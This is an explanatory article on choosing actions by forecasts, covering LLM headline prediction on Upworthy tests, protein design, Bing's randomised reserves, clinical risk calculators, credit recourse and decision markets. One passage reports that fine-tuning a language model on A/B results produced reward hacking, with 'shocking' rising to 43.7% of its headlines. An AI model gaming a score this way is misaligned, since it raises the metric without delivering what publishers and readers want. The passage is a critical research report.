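Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy tested several headlines for most of its articles, showing each reader one of them at random. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) used 17,681 of these tests, averaging 4.4 headlines each, to find out whether language models could pick the headline with the highest click rate.

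Their main model, a version of Meta's Llama-3 that they trained on 70% of the tests, picked the winner in 46.9% of the tests it hadn't seen. Without this training, GPT-4 picked the winner in 38–40% of tests, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as guessing. Ye and colleagues put the success rate of random guessing at 33%, although judging by the number of headlines per test, it should be about 25%. People they surveyed also did no better than chance, even on pairs of headlines whose click rates differed significantly.

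To see how many clicks the model's choices would bring, Ye and colleagues replayed the old tests on a computer. They took each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate and simulated new readers, so no real reader saw a headline because the model had picked it. The replay compared three methods:

- *Forecast only* shows everybody the headline with the highest predicted click rate.
- *A/B test* uses a fifth of the readers to test all the headlines equally, then shows the winner to the rest.
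- *Combined* starts from the forecasts and updates them as clicks come in.

The table gives the percentage difference in total clicks. The first column is the total number of readers divided by the number of headlines.

| Readers per headline | Forecast only vs A/B test | Combined vs forecast only | Combined vs A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +8.59% | +0.09% | +8.69% |
| 200 | +6.27% | +1.78% | +8.16% |
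| 400 | +2.66% | +3.02% | +5.76% |
| 1,000 | +0.05% | +5.02% | +5.08% |

With four headlines and 50 readers for each, the A/B test uses only 40 readers. Fewer than 2% of readers clicked on a typical headline, so the test would usually get one click or none and pick a headline almost at random. The 8.59% is therefore roughly the model's gain over a random choice. With 1,000 readers per headline, the A/B test does as well as the forecast.

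The combined method treats each forecast as if it came from 1,000 imaginary readers. If the model predicts a click rate of $p$, and $c$ of the first $n$ real readers click, the new estimate is

$$\frac{c + 1000\,p}{n + 1000}.$$

Suppose the forecast is 2% but only 1% of real readers click. The estimate falls to 1.5% after 1,000 readers and 1.1% after 9,000. The method also favours headlines that few people have seen, because their estimates are less certain. To guard against a forecast that is much too high, it calculates two optimistic estimates for each headline, one with the forecast and one without, and uses the lower.

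The replay probably makes learning from clicks look somewhat too good. Each headline had only about 3,600 real readers, so its recorded click rate typically differs from the true one by about 14% of its value. In the replay, these chance errors act as lasting differences between headlines, which the A/B test and the combined method can find and use. The gain from those errors would disappear with real readers.

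### When a winning word spreads

Upworthy's tests assigned headlines to readers at random, so differences between readers don't confound the data for a model trained on them. But editors chose the words in each headline, so the tests measure the effects of whole headlines rather than individual words. Suppose editors use the word "shocking" mostly when a headline also reveals a surprising fact. The model may predict more clicks for headlines with the word, even if the fact attracted those clicks, and a search would then add "shocking" to headlines that reveal nothing surprising.

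*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on A/B test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made the language more exaggerated and narrowed the vocabulary. The researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

Even if "shocking" does attract clicks, its effect could depend on how often readers see it. An A/B test changes one headline and leaves the rest of the site as it was, so none of those tests measured what happens when a publisher uses the word in nearly half of its headlines. Readers may get used to it.

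### Designed proteins

Laboratory searches have an advantage over searches based on most business records because researchers can make each training input themselves and measure the result. Bryant, Bashir and colleagues (2021), in *Deep diversification of an AAV capsid protein by machine learning*, redesigned part of a protein in the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They trained neural networks on measured variants of the protein, then used the networks to design new variants.

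The team made 201,426 variants and found that 110,689 (55%) could still form a shell and package DNA. More than half of the working variants differed from the original more than the average natural version of the virus does, with 12 to 29 changes in a segment of 28 amino acids. A forecaster trained on data from experiments can therefore be useful for inputs far from the original.

This was an easier goal than finding the best possible protein. Many sequences can produce a working shell, so a design could succeed without being close to the best. The result also doesn't show how well the networks predicted the size of an improvement, because each variant counted only as working or not working.

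### Small random changes at Bing

All these methods need a new experiment, or a replay of one, to test a particular choice. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to test many choices with the same data. The researchers made small random changes to the advertising system of Microsoft's Bing during normal operation, then used the records to estimate what would have happened under other settings.

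Without random changes, an effect estimated from Bing's records could have the wrong direction. Bottou and colleagues compared pages where the second advertisement had a similar predicted click rate, and found that it got slightly fewer clicks when the system expected many clicks on the top one. Across all pages, it got more. People clicked it 7.5% of the time when the system expected many clicks on the top advertisement, and 6.2% of the time when it expected few. The likely confounder is the user's intention, since people looking for something to buy click more on every advertisement.

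The experiment varied the *reserve*, the minimum score an advertisement needs to appear above the search results instead of at the side. For each page, the system multiplied the usual reserves by a random number $m$. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them were between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers recorded 22 million pages over five weeks.

To estimate the average result under a different distribution of multipliers, they weighted each page by how much more or less often its multiplier would occur:

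$$\hat{Y}^* = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \frac{P^*(m_i)}{P(m_i)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the result for page $i$, such as the number of clicks. $P$ is the distribution of multipliers in the experiment, and $P^*$ is the distribution whose effect they want to know. Suppose they want to lower the reserves by 18% on average while keeping the same relative random variation. A page with a multiplier of 0.6 then counts 2.2 times, because low multipliers would be more common under $P^*$, and a page with a multiplier of 1.3 counts 0.4 times.

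Bottou and colleagues checked the method by lowering the reserves by about 18% on a separate random set of pages. The measured numbers of advertisements and clicks, and the revenue, closely matched the estimates. The random changes themselves slightly increased the number of advertisements above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

This method doesn't need a list of confounders, because the system drew the multipliers at random and recorded them, but it does need overlap. If the experiment never used a multiplier $m$, then $P(m)$ is zero and no weighting can make up for the missing pages. If it rarely used $m$, a few pages get very large weights, and chance variation in their outcomes dominates the estimate.

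A common rule of thumb for the loss of precision is to divide the number of records by the average squared weight. The result is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. For Bing's 22 million pages, it works out as follows:

| Average reserve, relative to the usual one | Equivalent number of pages |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | 14 million |
| 1.5 | 3.5 million |
| 2 | 106,000 |
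| 3 | 33 |

The records are excellent for small changes and nearly useless for tripling the reserves.

Bottou and colleagues discard pages with very large weights so that the estimate doesn't rely on a few pages. They then widen the margin of error to allow for whatever the discarded pages might have shown. This separates uncertainty due to a small sample, which more records of the same kind would reduce, from uncertainty due to settings the experiment barely tried. Reducing the second kind requires larger random changes.

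Researchers can use the same records to score many settings, including a different reserve for each kind of search query. But the records can't show how people would adapt to a permanent change. Users who see too many irrelevant advertisements may learn to ignore them, and advertisers may change their bids. Bottou and colleagues therefore estimate only what would have happened if neither group had reacted in these ways.

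### A fair test of a search

An experiment that compares only the winner with the original input can show that the winner is better, but not that the search helped. In the earlier example of a job-seeker with many versions of an application letter, the original letter might be so bad that almost any rewrite would beat it. A fair test therefore has to include letters that the search would have rejected:

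1. Record the forecaster's predicted gain for every letter before sending any of them.
2. Choose the winner, some letters with low scores and some picked at random, and include the original letter as the control.
3. Let chance decide which letter each employer receives.
4. Calculate each letter's realised gain, which is its interview rate minus the original letter's rate.
5. Fit a straight line to the realised and predicted gains.

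With $G_j$ for the realised gain of letter $j$ and $g_j$ for its predicted gain, the line is

$$G_j = a + b\,g_j + \text{error}.$$

The slope $b$ shows how much of a difference in predicted gain is real on average:

- With a slope of 1, a letter whose predicted gain is 10 points higher than another's really does 10 points better on average.
- With a slope of 0.2, it does 2 points better. The search still helps to choose a letter, but anyone deciding whether the improvement is worth its cost should divide the predicted difference by five.
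- With a slope of 0, it does no better, and the job-seeker could just as well pick a letter at random.

If employers prefer any other letter to the original, all the realised gains may be positive even though the slope is zero, because the intercept $a$ is positive. A predicted gain is right on average only if the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

A slope above 1 means the forecaster understates the differences. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports an error in this direction for Upworthy's headlines. Headlines phrased as questions had a click rate 0.116 percentage points lower than other headlines for the same article, while GPT-4o-mini predicted a difference of 0.045 points. This single comparison can't establish a slope for the model's predictions in general.

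The slope corrects for random errors, as the shrinkage factor does, but it also corrects for confounding, because the realised gains come from an experiment. In the employment office's search over 100 possible changes, shrinkage left most of the winner's false gain. A large enough trial of many of the changes would give a slope of about 0.07, which would reduce the predicted 18.4 points to the true 1.4.

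Testing low-scoring letters too also makes the estimate of the slope much more precise. Suppose the job-seeker has 1,000 letters and can test 40 of them with 200 employers each. If half of the 40 have scores near 20% and half have scores near 40%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.06. If all 40 have scores between 38% and 42%, it is about 0.5, and it is hard to tell a slope of 0 from a slope of 1.

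Testing only the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring letters would miss a bend in the line. The predictions may be accurate for ordinary letters but fail for the strange ones that a long search finds. The test should therefore include letters with middling scores and send the winner to enough employers to show whether its result falls well below the line. The slope applies to the forecaster and the kind of letters tested, so a search that goes on to much stranger letters needs a new test.

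## Risk scores and credit models used to advise people

Hospitals and banks use forecasters to advise people and make decisions about them, and they keep records of the scores, the decisions and the outcomes. These records have revealed several ways the advice can go wrong. But they rarely show whether following the advice helped, because people who follow it may differ from those who don't, as the job-seekers who chose the course did.

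### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The goal was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers also tried a program that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

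The project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. These patients also tend to seek help sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML*. The care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

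Suppose 8% of patients with asthma die with intensive care, 25% of them would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model that gives patients with asthma a risk of 8% is accurate, and it will stay accurate as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. An insurer that wants to predict deaths needs this number. But if a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will send home its patients with asthma, and a quarter of them will die. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is correct for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

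Gregory Cooper and colleagues, who reported on the pneumonia models in 1997, assumed that a patient with a low risk of death in hospital would also have a low risk at home. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show why this assumption fails.

Searching the model's inputs for a better predicted outcome would select having asthma. Limiting the search to things a hospital can change would rule that out, but the search still couldn't compare treatment at home with treatment in hospital. The model's 46 inputs include age, test results and X-ray findings, but not the planned treatment. If intensive care were added as an input, it could look harmful because doctors send the sickest patients there.

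The researchers decided not to test the neural networks on patients. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern, and they might have learned others that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone can find and change its weight on asthma. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 of the patients. It again predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, and also for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care.

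Setting the weight on asthma to zero prevents the worst mistake, but in the example above, the model would then give patients with asthma a risk of about 11%, when their risk at home is 25%. If hospitals sent almost none of them home, the records contain too little data to estimate the 25%, and Caruana points out that collecting the missing data would be unethical.

### Calculators with an adjustable input

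A patient searches a model's inputs by hand when she lowers the blood pressure figure in an online risk calculator and sees her predicted risk of a heart attack fall. In *Causal interpretation of clinical prediction models* (2020), Sperrin, Lin and colleagues say that people commonly change a model's inputs to show what an intervention might do, and warn that the results can mislead.

Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular disease fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. They entered the details of a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it. The model predicted an 11% risk over the next five years. When they changed only the medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. A search for inputs that lower the predicted risk could therefore lead to advice that she stop taking her medication.

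The likely confounder is a history of high blood pressure, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also raises the risk of disease. PREDICT has no input for this history. Fitting the model only to people who don't take the drug would not help, because it would still give her about the same 8%.

Lowering only the blood pressure input usually lowers the predicted risk, but the patient may have no way to change that input alone. If she starts medication, her blood pressure falls, but her answer to the medication question also changes to "yes", which raises the predicted risk in PREDICT. The calculator also gives the same prediction for someone whose systolic pressure reached 120 last month as for someone who has had that pressure all her life, if their other inputs are the same.

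A model of covid-19 deaths, fitted to the records of over 17 million British adults, gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. Its inputs included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, so the comparison left out part of smoking's harm (another case of the Table 2 fallacy). The researchers had warned against reading the result causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policy-makers at first thought smoking was protective, and that France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

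Who joins a study can also create a false gain. Only 5.5% of the people invited to join UK Biobank, a large British health study, agreed to take part. The developers of a cancer model fitted to its data suggested that dentists use the predictions to discuss fruit and exercise with patients. Suppose that two groups were more likely to volunteer: well-off people, who tend to live more healthily, and people with a biological risk of cancer. Volunteers with unhealthy habits would then be more likely than other volunteers to have that biological risk. The model would link their habits to cancer even if changing those habits did not affect their risk.

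### Prediction under a stated treatment

A score can also be misleading because of treatments that patients start later. British doctors use QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to decide who should take statins. Its developers studied people who weren't taking statins at the start, but didn't account for whether they began later. Some people may therefore have a low score only because similar patients went on to take the drug, whereas a patient deciding about statins needs to know her risk without them.

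"Risk" can mean several things when treatment may start later. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, illustrate this with 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimate these chances over ten years:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Dying, if nobody received a kidney transplant | 59–62% |
| Dying, with transplants as available in the data | 43% |
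| Dying before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Being alive without having had a transplant | 5% |

The first row is a range because it comes from four methods. The model has only two inputs, age and type of dialysis, so it isn't meant for real patients. Still, someone considering a transplant needs the figure in the first row, together with the risk of dying after a transplant. The other three figures depend on who gets transplants, so they would no longer be accurate if doctors used them to change who gets one.

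Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the outcome under each option, a method they call *prediction under interventions*. If $T$ is the treatment, $X$ what the doctor knows about the patient when deciding, and $L$ any other confounders, the target for a single treatment decision is

$$P(Y \mid do(T=t), X=x) = \sum_l P(Y \mid T=t, X=x, L=l)\, P(L=l \mid X=x).$$

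A patient using the calculator doesn't have to enter $L$, because the formula averages over it, but the developers must have recorded it. For PREDICT, they would need each person's history of high blood pressure, even if the finished calculator didn't have a field for it.

As with any adjustment, $X$ and $L$ together must meet the back-door condition, and the method needs overlap and a well-defined treatment. Doctors often start treatment because a patient has got worse, so the records must also include repeated measurements and the dates when each treatment started and stopped.

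Analysts can estimate the risk without treatment by following each patient until she starts treatment, and giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble those who have started. If one in four patients with rising blood pressure stays untreated, each of those untreated patients is counted four times.

In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) use similar weights to check a finished model. An ordinary accuracy test can't do this, because nobody knows what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, and those who stayed untreated are a selected group. They tried the method in simulations and on models for allocating donor livers. None of the 13 earlier studies they cite from a review had tested its predictions at all. However, the check relies on the same kind of records as the model, so a confounder missing from both could make a wrong prediction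 look right.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, favour combining the two sources and taking the effect of treatment from trials. For example, if a woman's untreated risk is 12% and trials show that a drug cuts the risk by a quarter, her risk with the drug is 9%. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that the estimate of her untreated risk is accurate and that the drug works as well for her as for the people in the trials.

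Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that prediction models without a causal basis are futile or harmful, arguing that the models are meant to predict who will have the outcome. This is a fair defence of using a score to decide whom to examine, or whom to offer a treatment that trials have shown to work for such people. It doesn't justify changing an input and treating the fall in predicted risk as a benefit.

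### When many borrowers follow the same advice

In lending, an applicant can often change a credit model's inputs without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose a bank predicts repayment from one input, whether an applicant has at least £2,000 in her account, and lends to people whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have the money, and 90% of them would repay. Of the other 500, 60% would repay. The bank tells the people it rejects to raise their balance to £2,000.

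Some of them borrow the money from relatives for a week and apply again. The bank accepts them, but their chance of repaying is still 60%. If $n$ people do this and the bank then refits its model, the repayment rate for applicants with at least £2,000 is

$$\frac{450 + 0.6\,n}{500 + n}.$$

With 100 followers the repayment rate is 85%, and with 250 it is exactly 80%. If all 500 follow the advice, the rate is 75%, and the refitted model rejects everybody, including the people who already had the money. The advice would have kept working if a higher balance had raised the followers' chance of repaying to 90%, for instance by helping them through a month without wages.

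*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when advice still works after the model is refitted. It calls advice *performatively valid* if the best refitted model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted, however many of the new records come from people who followed the advice. In the paper's main example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. A master's degree teaches people to program, while activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is mostly a sign that they already can. Applicants can use software to fake that activity, and if many do, a refitted model will stop counting it in their favor.

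Even advice to change a real cause can stop working. In another of their examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and everyone has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest only the qualified are. The company invites anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

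The model rejects only people with no degree and no GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified. It gives people with a degree a 55% chance of being qualified, so the predicted gain from getting one is 55 points. But everyone it rejects has an autonomy of 55 or less, and a degree qualifies only those above 45, so the true gain is 10/55, or about 18 points. If a fifth of the data used to refit the model comes from people who followed the advice, only about 43% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. A method that recommended only changes with at least a 50% chance of making someone qualified would not have suggested the degree.

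König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes stays valid under certain conditions. One condition is that the hidden influences are redrawn before the next application. A patient's mood might change in this way from day to day, but autonomy doesn't.

They also compared three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and a model of college grades. After they refitted the predictive model, with a third of the data coming from people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate for ordinary counterfactual explanations fell by nearly 80% in the college setting. It fell just as far for the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues, which works out the consequences of each action but still aims at acceptance. The acceptance rate didn't fall in any setting for advice that aims at real improvement, which had also done better in earlier simulations.

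König and colleagues made a sign of the outcome easier to change than a cause, so the first two methods always chose the sign. The gap could be much smaller where signs are hard to fake. The college setting uses real data, but only to fit an assumed causal model, and no student received advice. The results support the theory but can't show how often real borrowers or applicants lose out.

### Models that stay accurate by doing harm

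In the lending example, a drop in accuracy would warn the bank of the problem, but a medical model can become more accurate because of the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It predicts who will survive six months and treats only those with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

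Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat them all:

| Tumour | Survive with radiotherapy | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 20% |

Under the new policy, 30 more patients die within six months. The model's *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because survivors and patients who died now differ more. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

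The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. A check of *calibration*, meaning whether the predicted percentages match what happens, would reveal a problem, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. But the hospital might conclude that the model is out of date and refit it. The new model would correctly predict 20%, which would seem to confirm that treating these patients is pointless.

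Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not improved anyone's treatment. If the same predictions are right both times, outcomes are unchanged for each group of patients, either because doctors treat the group as before or because the change in treatment made no difference. So if a model improves treatment, some of its predictions should become wrong. When doctors give an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, and the AUC falls.

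In the simple case they study, with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the old and new policies:

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat those with the best prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
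| Treat those with the best prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

These results come from theory and numerical experiments, not from patients, so they don't show how common such harm is. But policies like the one in the example do exist. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with poor prospects treatment that probably wouldn't help them.

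A model's accuracy in use, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether its advice is right. A hospital has to look at what happens to its patients. Comparing outcomes before and after it adopts the model is a weak test, because other treatments may have changed in the meantime. Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which hospitals or doctors get the model, then compare how their patients do. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the advice and people's response to it. If patients do no better, the researchers still have to find out whether the advice was wrong or the doctors ignored it.

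## Decision markets, where forecasts choose the action

In a *decision market*, the forecasts determine which action is taken, whereas a doctor can ignore a risk score. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea in April 1996, according to his article *My Best Idea* (2026). He uses the word *futarchy* for governing an organisation or a country this way.

Decision markets build on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a certain event happens. If a contract trades at 63 cents, the traders give the event a chance of about 63%. A decision market has one such market for each possible action. For example, the employment office could open one market on whether a job-seeker will find work if she takes the course, and another on whether she will find work if she doesn't. When trading ends, the office takes the action whose contract has the higher price, cancels all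 trades in the other market and refunds the traders.

A decision market is an input search with a crowd as the forecaster. Each price is the score for one version of the case, and the office takes the action with the highest price. The prices also determine which forecast anyone can check, since nobody will see what would have happened under the other action. Traders make or lose money only on the action the office takes, so the rule for choosing an action affects what they are willing to pay.

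### When someone else decides

An organisation can also treat the prices as advice and let a person decide. If the job-seeker chooses for herself whether to take the course, the prices should be 63 cents with the course and 37 cents without it. Most of the gap will again be due to motivation.

A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made this point with an imaginary US election. The chance of a nuclear attack is 2/7 whichever candidate someone puts in office, but the chance given that a candidate wins differs between the two. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, discusses real prices from 2022 that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to cause an escalation. They may also have seen declaring one as a sign that leaders were aggressive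 and likely to take other risks.

Hanson calls the problem *decision selection bias*, and he had listed it in the slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. It can reverse the market's advice. Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and only the board knows which. Its shares will have these values:

| | Chief executive dismissed | Chief executive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Company in trouble | $100 | $60 |
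| Company healthy | $110 | $120 |
| Average | $105 | $90 |

Given what the traders know, dismissing the chief executive is better by $15. But the board will dismiss him only if the company is in trouble, so the shares are worth $100 conditional on his dismissal and $120 conditional on his staying. Choosing the option with the higher price would therefore mean keeping him.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* contains a similar example, which he designed as a worst case. He argues that the problem is rare and arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't include. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, or letting the market make the decision directly.

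### Bets that are cancelled when they look bad

In 2025 Dynomight argued that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, because cancelled bets give traders a reason to overpay. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so its average chance is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads. Before the flip, a machine measures the coin, and if the chance of heads is below 50%, the buyer gets a refund. The contract is worth 60 cents instead of 40, because the purchase stands only if the coin has a 60% chance of heads.

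A market can do what the machine does, but less well. If other traders discover that a coin is bad before trading ends, its price will fall and early buyers will get their money back. When that discovery is likely, early buyers can pay more than 40 cents.

Dynomight devised an example in which a decision market puts two options in the wrong order, and Bolton Bailey turned it into a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Everyone learns which kind it is 24 hours before trading ends. The market then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

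Before the announcement, B is the slightly worse coin, but *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that its price rose to 90 cents. Another user opened extra markets meant to correct the price, but these failed to do so.

To see why someone might pay 90 cents, let $x$ be the price of B, and let $q$ be the chance that the market rejects B if it turns out to be all tails. A buyer gets $1 if B is all heads. If it is all tails, she gets $x$ back with probability $q$ and otherwise loses everything. She breaks even if

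$$x = 0.59 + 0.41\,q\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{0.59}{1 - 0.41\,q}.$$

B would be worth 59 cents if the market never rejected an all-tails coin, and $1 if it always did. A price of 90 cents implies that $q$ is about 84%, and B is worth more than A when $q$ is above about 4%. These figures assume that traders care only about average winnings and that the market never rejects an all-heads coin.

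Coin B turned out to be all heads. If it had been all tails, its price should have crashed after the announcement and the market should have flipped A. Nobody could observe that case, so the 84% is only an inference from the price.

The high early price also didn't lead to a bad decision, because everyone knew what B was by the time the market chose a coin. A market that always chose correctly would get heads 59% + 0.41 × 60% = 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% from always flipping A. The price would have misled only someone who used it a day or more before the end to decide which coin to flip right away.

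### Price, then information, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin price was biased but thinks organisations can avoid the problem. The bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and the decision then depends on that information. If the organisation announces the decision time just before it decides, little new information can come out in between. Letting insiders trade also helps because it gets their information into the price earlier.

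Hanson's article also deals with another of Dynomight's examples, in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day, a random draw gives a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns what coin B is. Either event is equally likely to happen first. If B has the higher price until then, and the market always rejects a coin known to be all tails, a buyer breaks even at

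$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41\,x),$$

which gives about 74 cents. This time the market may choose B without ever learning what it is. With the original coins, that costs only one percentage point. But if A landed heads 70% of the time, B would still have the higher price, and the market would pick a 59% chance over a 70% one.

Hanson also finds a large bias in this case. He proposes holding a separate decision market just before each possible decision time, with the options of flipping A, flipping B or waiting. The price of flipping B would then apply to a flip made before anyone learns more, so it should be close to 59 cents. This seems right for the coins, although an organisation with many possible decision times would need a lot of markets, each with enough traders to set a sensible price.

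### Bids that would trigger the decision

Critics of Dynomight's argument also pointed out that a trader can't count on a refund if her own bid causes the decision. Suppose a coin will be flipped only if the market price ends above 50 cents, and everyone believes the coin has a 40% chance of heads. Someone who expects others to study the coin might pay 45 cents. But if she pushes the price to 51 cents just before the market closes, her bid causes the flip, and she has paid 51 cents for a contract worth 40.

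On this view, the prices of options that are unlikely to win may be wrong, but nobody should push an option into first place unless they believe it belongs there. The argument works when trading is about to end and no one will learn anything more. It doesn't work for early bids in Bailey's market, where buyers put B in first place because they expected the announcement to protect them. In the version with a random ending, the buyers' reasoning applies right up to the decision.

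*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that traders can create the bias without any announcement. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders think the market will approve such a waste only when the economy is strong, they will expect higher welfare conditional on approval, and their bids will make approval more likely.

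This argument works only if approval reveals something about the economy that traders don't already know. At the very end of trading, when everyone can see which price is higher, approval should reveal little. The effect is more plausible when the decision depends on an average price over several days, or when traders have private information that comes out gradually. The post supports the argument with a mathematical model but gives no example of a market approving a harmful policy for this reason.

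### Changing the payouts

If refunds distort the prices, a different way of paying traders might seem to be the answer. Dynomight proved that it can't be a complete one as long as the market cancels bets on low-priced options. Suppose a trader pays $x$, the final price is $Y$ and the outcome is $Z$. The payout can be any function $f(x, Y, Z)$, except that it must equal $x$ if the final price is below a fixed threshold $c$. Now take two different sets of beliefs that meet these assumptions:

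- Both give the same chance, above zero, that the price will end below $c$.
- Both give the same probabilities for every combination of price and outcome when the price ends at $c$ or above.
- They give different average outcomes for the action when the price ends below $c$.

The expected payout is

$$E[f] = x\,P(Y < c) + P(Y \ge c)\,E[f \mid Y \ge c].$$

Every part of this is the same under both sets of beliefs, so a trader would pay the same for the contract under either, even though the expected result of taking the action, $E[Z]$, differs. For example, two traders might both expect a coin to reach the threshold half the time and to land heads in 60% of those cases. One thinks it would land heads in 40% of the other cases, and the other thinks it never would. They therefore put the overall chance of heads at 50% and 30%, but no payout function can make them bid differently.

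The proof shows that a price can't always reveal what a trader thinks the action would do. A decision-maker may only need the best action to have the highest price, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. But the coin markets show that prices can also rank actions in the wrong order.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues had already shown when payments can give experts a *strict* incentive to forecast honestly, meaning that an honest forecast earns more on average than any other. In their model, experts take turns changing the forecasts, and each is paid for how much her change improves them. They prove that payments can create a strict incentive if and only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. If an action has no chance of being taken, an expert's forecast for it can't affect her pay, so she has no reason to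 make it honest.

They also show how to set the payments. The decision-maker takes any scoring rule that rewards honesty in an ordinary prediction market, such as one based on the Brier score, and divides the payment by the probability of choosing the action that was taken. This scales up the payments for unlikely actions by exactly enough to offset how rarely they are taken.

### An example with a 5% chance

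In an example by Chen and colleagues, a manager wants to hire the developer who is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she improved only the forecast for A. If she pretends that B's chance is only 65%, the manager hires A and she is paid for improving A's forecast.

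To put numbers on this, suppose the manager pays $1,000 times the reduction in the squared error of the forecast for whoever is hired. By the expert's own beliefs, raising A from 60% to 70% is worth $1,000 × 0.1² = $10 on average if the manager hires A. Lowering B from 80% to 65% costs her $1,000 × 0.15² = $22.50 on average if the manager hires B. Now let the manager hire the developer with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The expert's average earnings are:

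| Rule | If she is honest | If she talks down B |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the higher forecast | $0 | $10 |
| 95% and 5%, ordinary payments | $0.50 | $8.38 |
| 95% and 5%, payments divided by the probability | $10 | −$12.50 |

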